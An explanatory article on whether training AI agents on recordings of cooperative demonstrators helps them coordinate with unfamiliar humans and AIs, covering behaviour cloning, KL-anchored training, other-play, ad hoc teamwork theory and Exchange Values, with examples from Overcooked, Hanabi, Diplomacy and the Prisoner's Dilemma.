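# Does training on cooperative demonstrators help AI agents coordinate with unfamiliar humans and AIs?

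## What is being transferred, and to whom

An AI agent can learn to cooperate from recordings of people or other agents cooperating well. Those whose recorded behaviour is used for training are called demonstrators. Researchers who train an agent this way usually want it to go beyond replaying the recordings and work with people and AIs who are not in them.

Suppose two cooks share a kitchen with two pots. One always fills the top pot while the other waits with a plate, and together they serve a lot of soup. An agent trained on recordings to copy the second cook does just as well when paired with the first. Then a stranger replaces the first cook and uses the bottom pot. The stranger cooks well, but the agent keeps waiting at the top pot because the soup came from there in every recording.

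Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a coordination test based on the video game Overcooked. In a kitchen with two pots, one of their agents ignored the bottom pot and waited for soup from the top one while its human partner filled the bottom one. This agent had practised only with itself and had not copied anyone, so narrow practice can cause this kind of rigidity even without imitation. Another of their agents, which had practised with a model of human players, used both pots.

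### The games

In the simplified Overcooked of Carroll and colleagues, two players work in a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each serving earns both players 20 points. This is a common-payoff game, meaning that all players receive the same reward, so a bad result comes from poor coordination rather than conflicting motives.

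When an agent shares a payoff with its partner, an unexpected move by the partner can leave the agent with much less than it planned for. "On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" (Carroll et al.) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects the human to join it in the best option, worth 8 points, and gets 1 when the human does something else. An agent can beat experts at Go without ever having played with a human, but that success is little evidence of how it would do as a teammate.

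Hanabi, a card game for two to five people, is also a common-payoff game. Players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints from the others to decide what to play or discard. A perfect game scores 25, and a third mistake ends the game with a score of zero.

In a mixed-motive game, players can gain by cooperating but also at each other's expense. Diplomacy is the largest example in this literature. Seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres and give their orders simultaneously. A unit can support another unit instead of moving. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk and can signal an alliance only through their moves.

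Melting Pot is a collection of games. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version has more than 50 environments and 250 test scenarios, which place the agent among background players it has not met.

The smallest of the recurring games is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. Repeating the game changes this, because a player can then be a conditional cooperator, who cooperates with those who cooperate and stops cooperating with those who do not.

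### Self-play, cross-play and conventions

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. It needs no demonstrators, and in cooperative games it often produces agents that score excellently with their copies but poorly with other partners. This is usually because the agents have learned a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate and works only if the partner follows it too.

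Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers, out of sight of each other, and earn a point if they pull the same one. Two agents that train together soon settle on a lever and score 1 every time. Two strangers with no shared convention can only guess, and score 0.1 on average. Real conventions are more complex but just as arbitrary. Carroll and colleagues cite Hanabi agents that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, a meaning no human would guess.

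Cross-play, the test that exposes such conventions, pairs agents that trained separately. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard formula for two players. Let $J$ be the expected score of a pair, and let $A$ and $B$ be two pairs from separate training runs, each with a player in seat 1 and a player in seat 2. The self-play score of $A$ is $J(A_1, A_2)$. The cross-play score swaps partners both ways and takes the average:

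$$XP(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,J(A_1,B_2) + J(B_1,A_2)\,\right]$$

A large drop from self-play to cross-play means that the agents lean on something their new partners lack.

Demonstrations are useful because some conventions are impossible to work out from the rules of a game. Bakhtin and colleagues take language as the clearest case, arguing that an agent that learned to communicate purely by self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English, however much computing power it had. It could learn English from records of English speakers.

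### What the demonstrations are for

Researchers use such records in three different ways, and the phrase "trained on human data" covers all of them.

The simplest method is to copy the demonstrator. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a model, called a clone, to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation. Carroll and colleagues trained theirs on roughly 16 recorded games per kitchen. This training doesn't use the score, so a clone does what the demonstrator would probably have done, mistakes included. It also has little to guide it in situations that the recordings don't contain. Some of the kitchen clones got stuck walking into each other, and the team had to add a rule that made a stuck clone take a random step.

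The clone can instead serve as a training partner for another agent, called a best response to the human model. Carroll and colleagues put the clone into the game as the second cook and trained a new agent to score well alongside it by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error for reward. This agent gets from the demonstrators an expectation of how people behave, rather than a tendency to act like them, and how well it plays with people depends on how accurate that expectation is. In two of the five kitchens the clone was a poor model of people, and Carroll and colleagues blame this for the agent's weaker results there. In simulation, the plain clone mostly scored between the self-play agents and the best response. Their study with human players left out the plain clone, so it could test only part of this ordering.

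Anchoring to human data lets the agent pursue reward but charges it for straying from the clone. In the version of Bakhtin and colleagues, player $i$ maximises

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the ordinary reward, $\pi_i$ the player's own policy (its probabilities for each action), $\pi_{-i}$ the policies of everyone else and $\tau_i$ the clone. The term $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another and is zero when they match. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of deviating.

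An example shows how the penalty $\lambda$ affects the agent's choices. Suppose the clone picks the top pot 90% of the time and the bottom pot 10%, and the bottom pot is currently worth one point more. The best anchored policy multiplies each of the clone's probabilities by $e^{\text{reward}/\lambda}$ and rescales them to add up to one. The agent then picks the bottom pot 11% of the time at $\lambda = 10$, 23% at $\lambda = 1$, and almost always at $\lambda = 0.1$.

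The same scheme also covers the other two uses. Bakhtin and colleagues let the $\lambda$ that the agent attributes to everyone differ from the one it uses itself. If both are high, the agent is close to a clone. If the attributed $\lambda$ is high but its own is low, the agent approaches a best response to the human model. If both are low, the human data have little effect. Their Diplomacy agent modelled the other players with higher $\lambda$ values than its own.

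Anchoring can improve a clone's play with surprisingly little loss of human likeness. In Diplomacy, an anchored player described in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) predicted human moves as accurately as the clone it was anchored to, and scored far better in play. For this reason, researchers also use anchoring to build test partners. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built stand-ins for human Hanabi partners by cloning human play and then improving the clones with anchored self-play.

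### How a partner can be unfamiliar

"New partner" can mean as many different things as "human data" can. The mildest case is a new individual who shares the demonstrators' habits. Dizdarević and colleagues gathered over 147,000 Hanabi games from one website, hanab.live. The players in these games all drew on a shared set of techniques called the H-group conventions. Another player from that site would be new to an agent trained on those games but would interpret most hints as the agent does.

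Carroll and colleagues' simulated tests were of this mild kind. They randomly split the recordings for each kitchen in half and made a clone from each half. One clone was used for training, and the other was a held-out partner, which appeared only in the test. Although both halves came from the same pool of players, the agent trained with the first clone did worse than an agent trained with the test clone itself.

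A partner with different habits is harder to coordinate with, and even a copy of the same model can have different habits. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of language models a maze to solve, with part of the map hidden from each. In one run, two copies of grok-3 misunderstood each other because one gave positions as row and column and the other as column and row. The mismatch was not immediately clear because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), read the same either way.

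Agents can fail with strangers even without a clash of conventions if their training had poor state coverage, meaning it included too small a share of the possible situations. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of many buttons. Each button lights an odd- or even-numbered bulb depending on the animal, and Bob, who sees only the bulb, has to name the animal. Odd and even mean the same thing whichever button Alice presses, so the two don't need to agree on a convention. Agents trained by self-play still failed with new partners because each Bob had seen only the bulbs his own Alice used. In a cooking game, an agent may fail with a cook who uses the other pot because of either poor coverage or a clash of conventions. The remedies differ because more varied experience can fix poor coverage but does not reveal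 which of two incompatible conventions a partner follows.

An agent trained only with skilled partners may coordinate poorly with unskilled ones. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an Overcooked agent to play with 32 others, each trained in a separate self-play run so that it could develop its own habits. The agent averaged 6.9 deliveries per game with unfamiliar skilled partners, but only 1.0 with untrained partners, which act more or less at random. Some drop is unavoidable, since an untrained partner contributes almost nothing. But a version that had also practised with beginner and half-trained partners made 8.6 deliveries with the same untrained partners, so most of the drop came from the limited range of skill among the first agent's training partners.

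Records of experts working together are likely to have this gap. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) discusses a game in which a knowledgeable player and a novice take turns pulling levers with uncertain payoffs, and the novice cannot pull the best one. The knowledgeable player sometimes has to consider pulling a worse lever just to show the novice its payoff. Two experts would have no reason to do this, so an agent that copied them would never see it.

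Finally, the partner may have other aims. For a while, a cook who is idle out of incompetence looks the same as one who is leaving the work to others, but patience is the right response only to the incompetent cook. The problem is harder in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two conditional cooperators will cooperate in every round, and so will two unconditional cooperators, so their records are identical. An agent trained to imitate either pair has no example of what to do when the other player defects.

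### Two research problems

Research on unfamiliar partners developed around two problems with similar names. The older one dates back to at least 1996, when Brafman and Tennenholtz studied an agent that teaches an inexperienced partner in a repeated joint task. *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams* (Bowling and McCracken, 2005) studied a single player in robot soccer that joins an unfamiliar team whose members have their own skills and ways of coordinating. Stone and colleagues, who count Brafman and Tennenholtz's work among the closest to their own, turned this into a general challenge called ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent joins teammates whose behaviour is unknown and adapts to them without prior agreement. Their model was pick-up football, where a good player takes the centre of the field among weaker players and a supporting role among better ones.

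They also proposed a test in which a candidate replaces a random member of a randomly drawn competent team, and the team's score is recorded. A rival candidate then goes through the same procedure, which is repeated over many teams and tasks. Exchange Values, which some researchers use to decide which demonstrators are worth copying, are based on a similar swap. The challenge remains open. Jing and colleagues trained sequence models on recorded play with one family of partners and tested them with hand-written partners of another kind. The models often scored below random baselines and did not improve as the games went on.

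Zero-shot coordination now commonly means coordinating with a partner never met in training, with no practice together. Hu and colleagues posed it in 2020 as a narrower problem, in which several designers build agents separately and must choose a learning method. The designers may agree on the method beforehand, but not on what the agents will do. Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, which trains an agent with a partner whose labels for interchangeable things, such as identical levers, are shuffled at random, so that the agent can't learn to rely on an arbitrary choice among them.

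The ten-lever game shows how much ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination can differ, because the best choice depends on the partners an agent expects. Suppose one lever is worth 0.9 and the other nine are worth 1. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis et al., 2021) points out that an ad hoc agent prepared for a population of self-play agents would pick at random among the nine, because those agents choose from the same nine. It would match its partner one time in nine. An agent built for zero-shot coordination pulls the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, and scores 0.9 with any partner built on the same principle, but it would score nothing with a self-play agent.

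Strouse and colleagues later treated "zero-shot coordination" and "ad hoc teamwork" as synonyms, while *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) classes zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players have identical rewards. The original distinction still matters for agents that learn from demonstrators. Hu and colleagues allowed no records of the partner's behaviour, so training on demonstrations falls outside their problem and is closer to ad hoc teamwork, which allows prior knowledge of likely teammates. Neither problem covers the hardest partners, those whose goals conflict with the common task. Mirsky and colleagues allow ad hoc teammates to have private goals, but not conflicting ones, which excludes a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

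## What theory says copying can and cannot carry over to a new partner

Behaviour cloning has a guarantee, but it covers only play with the partners in the recordings. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) prove it for a clone of a whole group in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*. If the clone's action probabilities are off by $\epsilon$ on average in the recorded situations, no player loses more than an amount proportional to $\epsilon T^2$ over a game of $T$ steps. This limit grows with the square of the game's length because one wrong move can lead the group into situations that were never recorded, where the clone may keep making mistakes until the game ends. More recordings reduce $\epsilon$ and therefore the possible loss.

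A new partner undermines this guarantee because the partner's actions help decide which situations come up.

### How a small difference in the partner grows

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, treat every new set of partners as a new environment. Let $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$ be the probability that situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$ when the agent plays $a$ and the partner plays $b$. If the partner follows policy $\pi$, the agent in effect faces

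$$P_\pi(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

The kitchen and its rules stay the same with a new cook, but $\pi$ and $P_\pi$ change. A clone that was accurate in the situations that arose with the old cook may be badly wrong in those that arise with the new one.

How much reward can the pair lose because of this? Suppose an agent plays $T$ steps with its old partner and then $T$ steps with a new one, without changing its own policy. The pair receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Suppose also that in any given situation, the two partners' action probabilities differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation, meaning that their probabilities of choosing from any given set of actions differ by at most $\delta$.

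Now imagine running the two games side by side from the same start. The random draws can be matched up so that, while both games are in the same situation, the two partners choose the same action with probability at least $1-\delta$. The games stay identical until the partners first choose differently, and the chance that this has happened by step $t$ is at most $t\delta$. Identical games pay the same. Once the games have split, their payments at any one step differ by at most 1, so the expected payments at step $t$ differ by at most $t\delta$. Adding up the steps gives

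$$|J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}}| \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\delta \;=\; \delta\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, the pair's score over 10 steps can change by at most 0.55 out of a possible 10. Over 400 steps the bound is 802, about twice the maximum possible score, so it doesn't constrain the score at all.

The bound is loose at that length, but tightening it does not help much. Replacing $t\delta$ with $1-(1-\delta)^t$ lowers it to 303 points, and in some games the agent does lose that much. One example is a game that pays one point per step until the partner makes a move that the old partner never made, and nothing from then on. The agent earns 400 points with its old partner, but about 97 with a new partner who makes such a move 1% of the time.

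In most games, mistakes do less damage. Tang and colleagues call a game recoverable if no single deviation can lower the demonstrators' score by more than a fixed amount $u$. If this holds for the agent and its old partner, the loss with the new partner is at most $\delta u T$. With $u = 5$, that bound is 20 points over 400 steps. But recovering means acting well in unfamiliar situations, which a clone has had the least chance to learn.

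Published bounds have a similar form. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (2021) bounds how much an agent's return can change when its opponents' policies change, using the total variation distance between the old and new policies. *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) bounds the loss when an agent misjudges what type of human it is working with, and part of that bound grows with the square of the game's effective length. The bound in *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) does not grow with length. If a new teammate makes every possible course of the game between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ times as likely as before, the average score changes by at most the same factor. Meeting this condition is much harder than being similar at each step. If the new teammate is 1% more likely than the old one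 to make each of 400 particular moves, that course of the game becomes more than 50 times as likely.

### What the recordings leave open

These bounds concern how far a new partner can take the game from the situations in the recordings. The agent's success then depends on what it does in the new situations, and recordings of good cooperation may contain no information about how to act in them.

Suppose recordings of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma show two players cooperating throughout and earning 30 points each. The players may be unconditional cooperators, or they may be playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then repeating the other player's last move. An agent that learns either policy matches the recordings perfectly and earns 30 points with any cooperator, but the two policies score differently against a player who always defects. The unconditional cooperator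 earns 0 points and the defector earns 50. Tit-for-tat earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9, and the defector earns 14.

A clone may be neither. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, analyse the textbook version of cloning, which plays each action as often as the demonstrators did in that situation and picks at random in situations they never encountered. Such a clone, if it looks only at the last round, would cooperate first and then cooperate or defect with equal probability in each later round, earning 4.5 points on average against the defector. A neural network would do something in between or something else, depending on how it generalises.

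Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) give the general result in *Matching Multiple Experts*. Two policies that produce exactly the same frequencies of situations and actions must agree in every situation that occurs, but they can differ in all the others. More recordings of mutual cooperation would therefore not distinguish tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation, but one recording with an early defection could. This makes recordings with mistakes more useful than perfect ones. If one player defects by accident in 1% of rounds, the other player's reaction appears in about 9% of ten-round recordings. Bergerault and colleagues suggest adding suboptimal play to the demonstrations as a possible improvement.

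They also show that an agent has to match the demonstrators' actions as well as the situations they reach. In a common-payoff game with three situations, the demonstrators visit all three equally often and earn two thirds of a point per step. A learner with mismatched actions also visits all three equally often but loses a point per step.

### The value gap and the regret gap

Tang and colleagues measure the difference between the two kinds of partner in two ways. Their running example is a navigation app that recommends routes to drivers and learns from an earlier version of itself. Some drivers follow every recommendation, while others take a different route when it suits them better.

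Let $\sigma_E$ be the demonstrators' joint policy and $\sigma$ the learned one, and let $J_i$ be player $i$'s expected score. The value gap assumes that everyone follows the policy:

$$\text{value gap} = \max_i \left[\,J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma)\,\right]$$

Regret is the most that any one player could gain by deviating while the others keep to the policy. If $\phi_i$ is a way for player $i$ to deviate, then

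$$R(\sigma) = \max_i \max_{\phi_i} \left[\,J_i(\sigma,\phi_i) - J_i(\sigma)\,\right], \qquad \text{regret gap} = R(\sigma) - R(\sigma_E)$$

In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the demonstrators play tit-for-tat and the learned policy always cooperates. Players in both pairs earn 30 points each, so the value gap is zero. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns 32 points, so the demonstrators' regret is 2. A player facing the learned policy can defect in every round and earn 50, so its regret is 20. The regret gap is 18, or $2(T-1)$ in a game of $T$ rounds.

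Tang and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the learner matches the demonstrators' behaviour exactly and has unlimited recordings. In their example, a deviation leads to a situation the demonstrators never reached but would have handled well. The learner has no recordings of that situation, so it has to guess, and its regret gap grows in proportion to the length of the game. Copying the demonstrators accurately enough does always keep the value gap small.

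Regret measures how much a player can gain by deviating, so it suits a partner with selfish aims but not a clumsy one. In a common-payoff game where the demonstrators already earn the maximum, no player can gain by deviating, so a perfect clone has a regret gap of zero. The clone may still fail badly when a new cook blocks a doorway that the old cook always kept clear, a failure that the partner-shift bound covers but the regret gap does not.

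### Data, queries and assumptions that close the regret gap

One remedy is to use demonstrations that cover every situation. Tang and colleagues show that if the demonstrators spend at least a share $\beta$ of their time in each situation, cloning keeps the regret gap within an amount proportional to $\epsilon u T/\beta$. This can still be large, because $1/\beta$ is 10,000 if the rarest situation takes up one step in 10,000. Their algorithm MALICE removes this factor by giving more weight to recorded situations that a deviation would make more common. Practice in the environment alone does not remove it, since inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the recordings and then trains on it by trial and error, has the same $1/\beta$ in its bound.

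Another remedy is the algorithm BLADES, which has each player deviate in every way under consideration, asks the demonstrators what they would do in the resulting situations, and trains on their answers. The original demonstrations therefore don't need to cover those situations. In a kitchen, this would mean asking the cooks what they would do if their partner started using the other pot.

Both algorithms loop over all possible deviations, and Freihaut and colleagues point out that the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of situations. They also work out how many recordings cloning needs, mainly for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Their bound is proportional to a coefficient that compares how often a situation would arise against an opponent who exploits the clone with how often it appears in the recordings. The bound shrinks with the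 square root of the number of recordings, so a coefficient ten times larger takes a hundred times as many recordings to offset. If the opponent can reach a situation that the recordings lack, the coefficient is infinite. Every method that learns only from recordings then leaves a gap in some games, even with infinite data and full knowledge of the rules.

Freihaut and colleagues present two algorithms that use queries to avoid the coefficient altogether. The first requires a subroutine that computes best responses, and it needs about 16 times as many queries to halve the remaining gap. The second doesn't require the subroutine, but its bound on the number of queries grows 256-fold for the same improvement.

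Recordings that cover everything a sensible opponent would do can still leave a clone unprepared for other opponents. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) gives an example in which one player can choose a move that the demonstrators would have punished. A rational opponent would avoid that move, so it hardly ever appears in the recordings. The clone therefore doesn't learn how to punish it, which makes the bad move profitable. As a result, new partners who play badly can be harder for a clone to handle than those who play well.

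These negative results rest on the assumption that all situations are unrelated. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and describes situations by shared features. An agent can then apply what it learned in one situation to a similar one it has never seen, and the coefficient can be far smaller. For example, a cook who learned "go to the pot that is nearly done" rather than "go to the top pot" can use either pot. The features must still carry enough information, because if they described all situations identically, the coefficient would be minimal but the agent could not represent good play. Viano and colleagues also built a neural network version that queries the expert, and it clearly outperformed cloning at Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4.

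Cloning is also safe if each demonstrator plays a dominant strategy, meaning a policy that is best whatever the others do. Bergerault and colleagues prove that the most any player can then gain by deviating from the cloned policies is proportional to the cloning error. Most cooperation doesn't meet this condition. In a lever game, the best lever depends on which one the partner pulls. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the dominant strategy is to defect, and the repeated game has no dominant strategy because the best reply to tit-for-tat is a poor reply to a player who always defects.

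When an agent learns from a fixed dataset, theorists usually require the data to cover every case in which one player departs from an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) points out that this condition is circular, because checking in advance whether a dataset meets it requires knowing the equilibrium the agent is supposed to find.

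*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) comes closest to the case of a newcomer joining a cooperative group. In it, an agent sees recordings of a population's members playing a repeated game with each other and then has to cooperate with one of them. The number of recordings needed for pure imitation grows exponentially with the length of the game, because each move may depend on everything that came before. With two actions per player, there are 262,144 possible histories before the tenth round.

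The proposed solution is to imitate for only part of the game. The agent copies a member of the population until the pair's average play is close to an efficient outcome, then commits to a strategy that gives the partner a reason to stay there or move to something better. This takes far fewer recordings, but it assumes that members respond sensibly to their own payoffs and that they usually cooperate well with each other. With only the first assumption, even unlimited recordings may not be enough. A member might also begin with a handshake, a fixed series of moves that identifies it, and switch to defensive play if the reply is wrong. A newcomer with no recordings could not discover the handshake by reasoning about payoffs.

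Villin and colleagues use no demonstrators and instead train against the worst-case mixture of the partners they have. The resulting policy scores at least as well on any other mixture of the same partners. This protects against misjudging how common each kind of partner is, but not against kinds missing from training.

### Conventions without recordings

A handshake is a convention, and the lever game shows why conventions are a problem for strangers. Two players score only if they pull the same lever, and they can't agree on one beforehand. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9, so strangers do best if both pull the 0.9 lever, because they can't tell which of the other nine their partner would choose.

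The other-play method of Hu and colleagues finds this answer by training. It starts from the game's symmetries, written $\Phi$, which are the ways of relabelling situations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Self-play maximises $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$, the score of two policies trained together. Other-play maximises the average score when one of them goes through a random relabelling $\phi$:

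$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[\,J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\,\right]$$

If both players have settled on lever 3, the relabelling is equally likely to move the partner to any of the nine equal levers, and the pair averages 0.11. It cannot move the 0.9 lever, because no other lever has that value, so a pair that settles on it always earns 0.9. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) gets the same answer by building the symmetries into the policies, and *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses equal levers with scrambled numbers to test language models.

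In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues' other-play method used the fact that swapping the card colours doesn't change the game. Agents from a strong self-play method scored 23.97 with their training partners but 2.52 in cross-play. Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and adding a training task in which agents predict whether their own cards are playable raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best other-play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points already earned when a third mistake ended the game. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, so its score with similar agents was a poor predictor of its score with people.

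Other-play removes only conventions that depend on labels. One of the Hanabi agents used a hint about any colour to mean that the partner should play the fifth card. This convention is as arbitrary as one based on red and yellow, but other-play doesn't remove it because swapping the colours doesn't change its meaning.

Treutlein and colleagues formalized the idea with a label-free coordination game, in which each designer trains a team on a copy of the same task with randomly changed labels. One agent from each team then plays in the original task. Hu and colleagues had assumed that only one policy would score highest when they argued that other-play was the best method for this setting.

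Other-play can fail when several plans score equally well. In a game with two levers and two rounds, players get 1 point for matching and lose 1 for failing to match, and each sees the other's first move before the second round. In the first round they can only guess. If they happen to match, they can match again by both repeating their move or by both switching. Either plan averages 0.5 points over the two rounds, and other-play rates them equally. But a player who repeats and a player who switches average −0.5 together. Treutlein and colleagues found that training with other-play produced each plan about equally often, so independently trained agents would average about zero when paired.

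Treutlein and colleagues fixed this with a tie-breaking rule that scores each plan with a randomly initialised neural network and picks the highest-scoring one. They proved that this is optimal in the label-free problem, provided that everyone uses the same rule. But a shared random network is itself an arbitrary convention, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without those. They concluded that the formal problem did not serve its purpose. They proposed letting designers agree on general ideas but not on code, parameters or random seeds, though they admitted that the line between the two is vague.

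### Conventions from a few observations

If the agent will join an existing group, a little data can settle what no reasoning could. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, combine self-play with a small set $\mathcal{D}$ of situations and actions sampled from the group. In simulation, each player $i$ maximises

$$J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

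The first term is the ordinary reward. The second rises as the policy gives more probability to the recorded actions, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This anchors the policy to data, but with a handful of observations instead of a full clone. The observations only have to show which convention the group uses, because the policy can learn the rest through self-play.

Lerer and Peysakhovich support this with a theorem about a simpler learning process, in which two players take turns switching to the best reply to each other. The starting policies that lead to a given convention are its basin of attraction. Setting the starting policies to match the recorded actions, where there are any, never shrinks the basin of the group's convention, and at least one possible observation enlarges it. The theorem applies when each player has more reason to follow a convention the more closely the other follows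 it, as with driving on the right. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) adds that starting from a model already trained on the data can only improve the odds of reaching the group's convention.

Demonstration data should guide the start of learning, and its influence should then fade, because permanently fixing a player's behavior can create new stable outcomes. For example, suppose five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who makes the same choice. They can all settle on A or all on B. If one player is forced to choose A throughout, a third outcome becomes stable, in which that player chooses A and the other four choose B.

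In a traffic simulation, ten agents drove around a grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Twenty self-play runs produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and on the right. Twenty observations, two for each driver, were enough for a newcomer to learn which side to drive on. Cloning those observations did not produce a competent driver.

In one communication game, a speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal, and a listener had to go there. With 20 symbols available, at least 6,840 languages were possible. Cloning worked for the speaker, who needed only one symbol for each landmark. It failed badly for the listener, who also had to learn to move around. Adding self-play solved this with relatively few observations.

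The third test was a hunting game in which a player could collect plants worth 1 point alone, or both players could catch a stag together and earn 5 points each. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt together, because hunting is worthwhile only if the partner hunts too. Agents trained with the new method and a moderate amount of data from hunters often did learn to, and they then outscored pairs that had trained together without data. Demonstrations can therefore lead an agent to a higher-scoring convention as well as one that fits its partner's.

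All the partners in these tests were artificial agents with a settled convention, and Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that future partners will play some equilibrium.

### Which method suits which partner

The lever game with nine levers worth 1 and one worth 0.9 gives a simple comparison. Suppose a recorded group always pulls one of the nine. The average scores are then:

| Agent | With the recorded group | With unrelated self-play agents | With other-play agents |
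|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the recorded group | 1 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Uses other-play | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Uses self-play without data | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

A few observations of the group that an agent will join help it more than other-play does. But observations of one group, no matter how many, don't help the agent coordinate with a group that has settled on a different lever. When there are no recordings, other-play is the better choice if the other designers have agreed to use it and the game's symmetries are known. Its Hanabi result suggests that it can also help agents coordinate with people, who have made no such agreement.

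Plain cloning does as well as observationally augmented self-play in the lever game, where copying the group takes a single action. It does worse when there are too few recordings to teach the whole task, as in the traffic game. Self-play can make up for this only if the designer has a simulator and knows the rewards. Otherwise, the designer has to either collect more varied recordings or ask the demonstrators.

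Assuming that the demonstrators are playing an equilibrium also helps with the Prisoner's Dilemma, although Lerer and Peysakhovich left games with conflicting interests to future work. The assumption rules out two unconditional cooperators, because either could gain by defecting. It doesn't rule out two tit-for-tat players, or two players who cooperate until the first defection and then defect forever, if the game has no known last round and later rounds matter enough to them. Recordings of unbroken cooperation fit both of these strategies, but the two can get different results with a new partner. Suppose the partner always cooperates except for one accidental defection in the third of ten rounds. Tit-for-tat retaliates once, and the pair earns 58 of a possible 60 points. The unforgiving player never cooperates again, and the pair earns 52.

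## Simulations that copy chosen demonstrators

A large set of recordings usually includes some bad partners, and an agent trained to imitate the whole set copies them along with the good ones. Picking out the good partners is hard in a team game because the score is shared and doesn't show who was at fault. For example, a strong cook and a partner who blocks the doorway may deliver less soup than two average cooks.

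*Select to Perfect* (Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each demonstrator contributes, then copies only the best contributors' behavior. Other researchers choose demonstrators who can adapt to a particular partner. Most of the evidence on both approaches comes from simulations, where designers can generate as many partners as they like.

### The Exchange Value

The measure that Franzmeyer and colleagues use is the Exchange Value, the expected change in a group's score when one member is swapped in for another chosen at random. If all teams are the same size, it is the average score of the teams that include player $i$ minus the average score of the teams that don't:

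$$EV_i = \underset{C \ni i}{\text{mean}}\; v(C) \;-\; \underset{C \not\ni i}{\text{mean}}\; v(C)$$

Here $C$ is a team and $v(C)$ is its score. If several team sizes are possible, the Exchange Value is the average of this difference over the sizes.

Suppose four cooks, A, B, C and D, have worked in every possible pair. The scores were 10 for A and B, 8 for A and C, 4 for A and D, 6 for B and C, 2 for B and D, and 0 for C and D.

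| Cook | Average with this cook | Average without | Exchange Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.33 | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 4.67 | 5.33 | −0.67 |
| D | 2 | 8 | −6 |

A simpler filter would keep the best games. The three best pairs are AB, AC and BC, so a clone trained on those games would copy C as often as A or B. Keeping the cooks with positive Exchange Values leaves only A and B.

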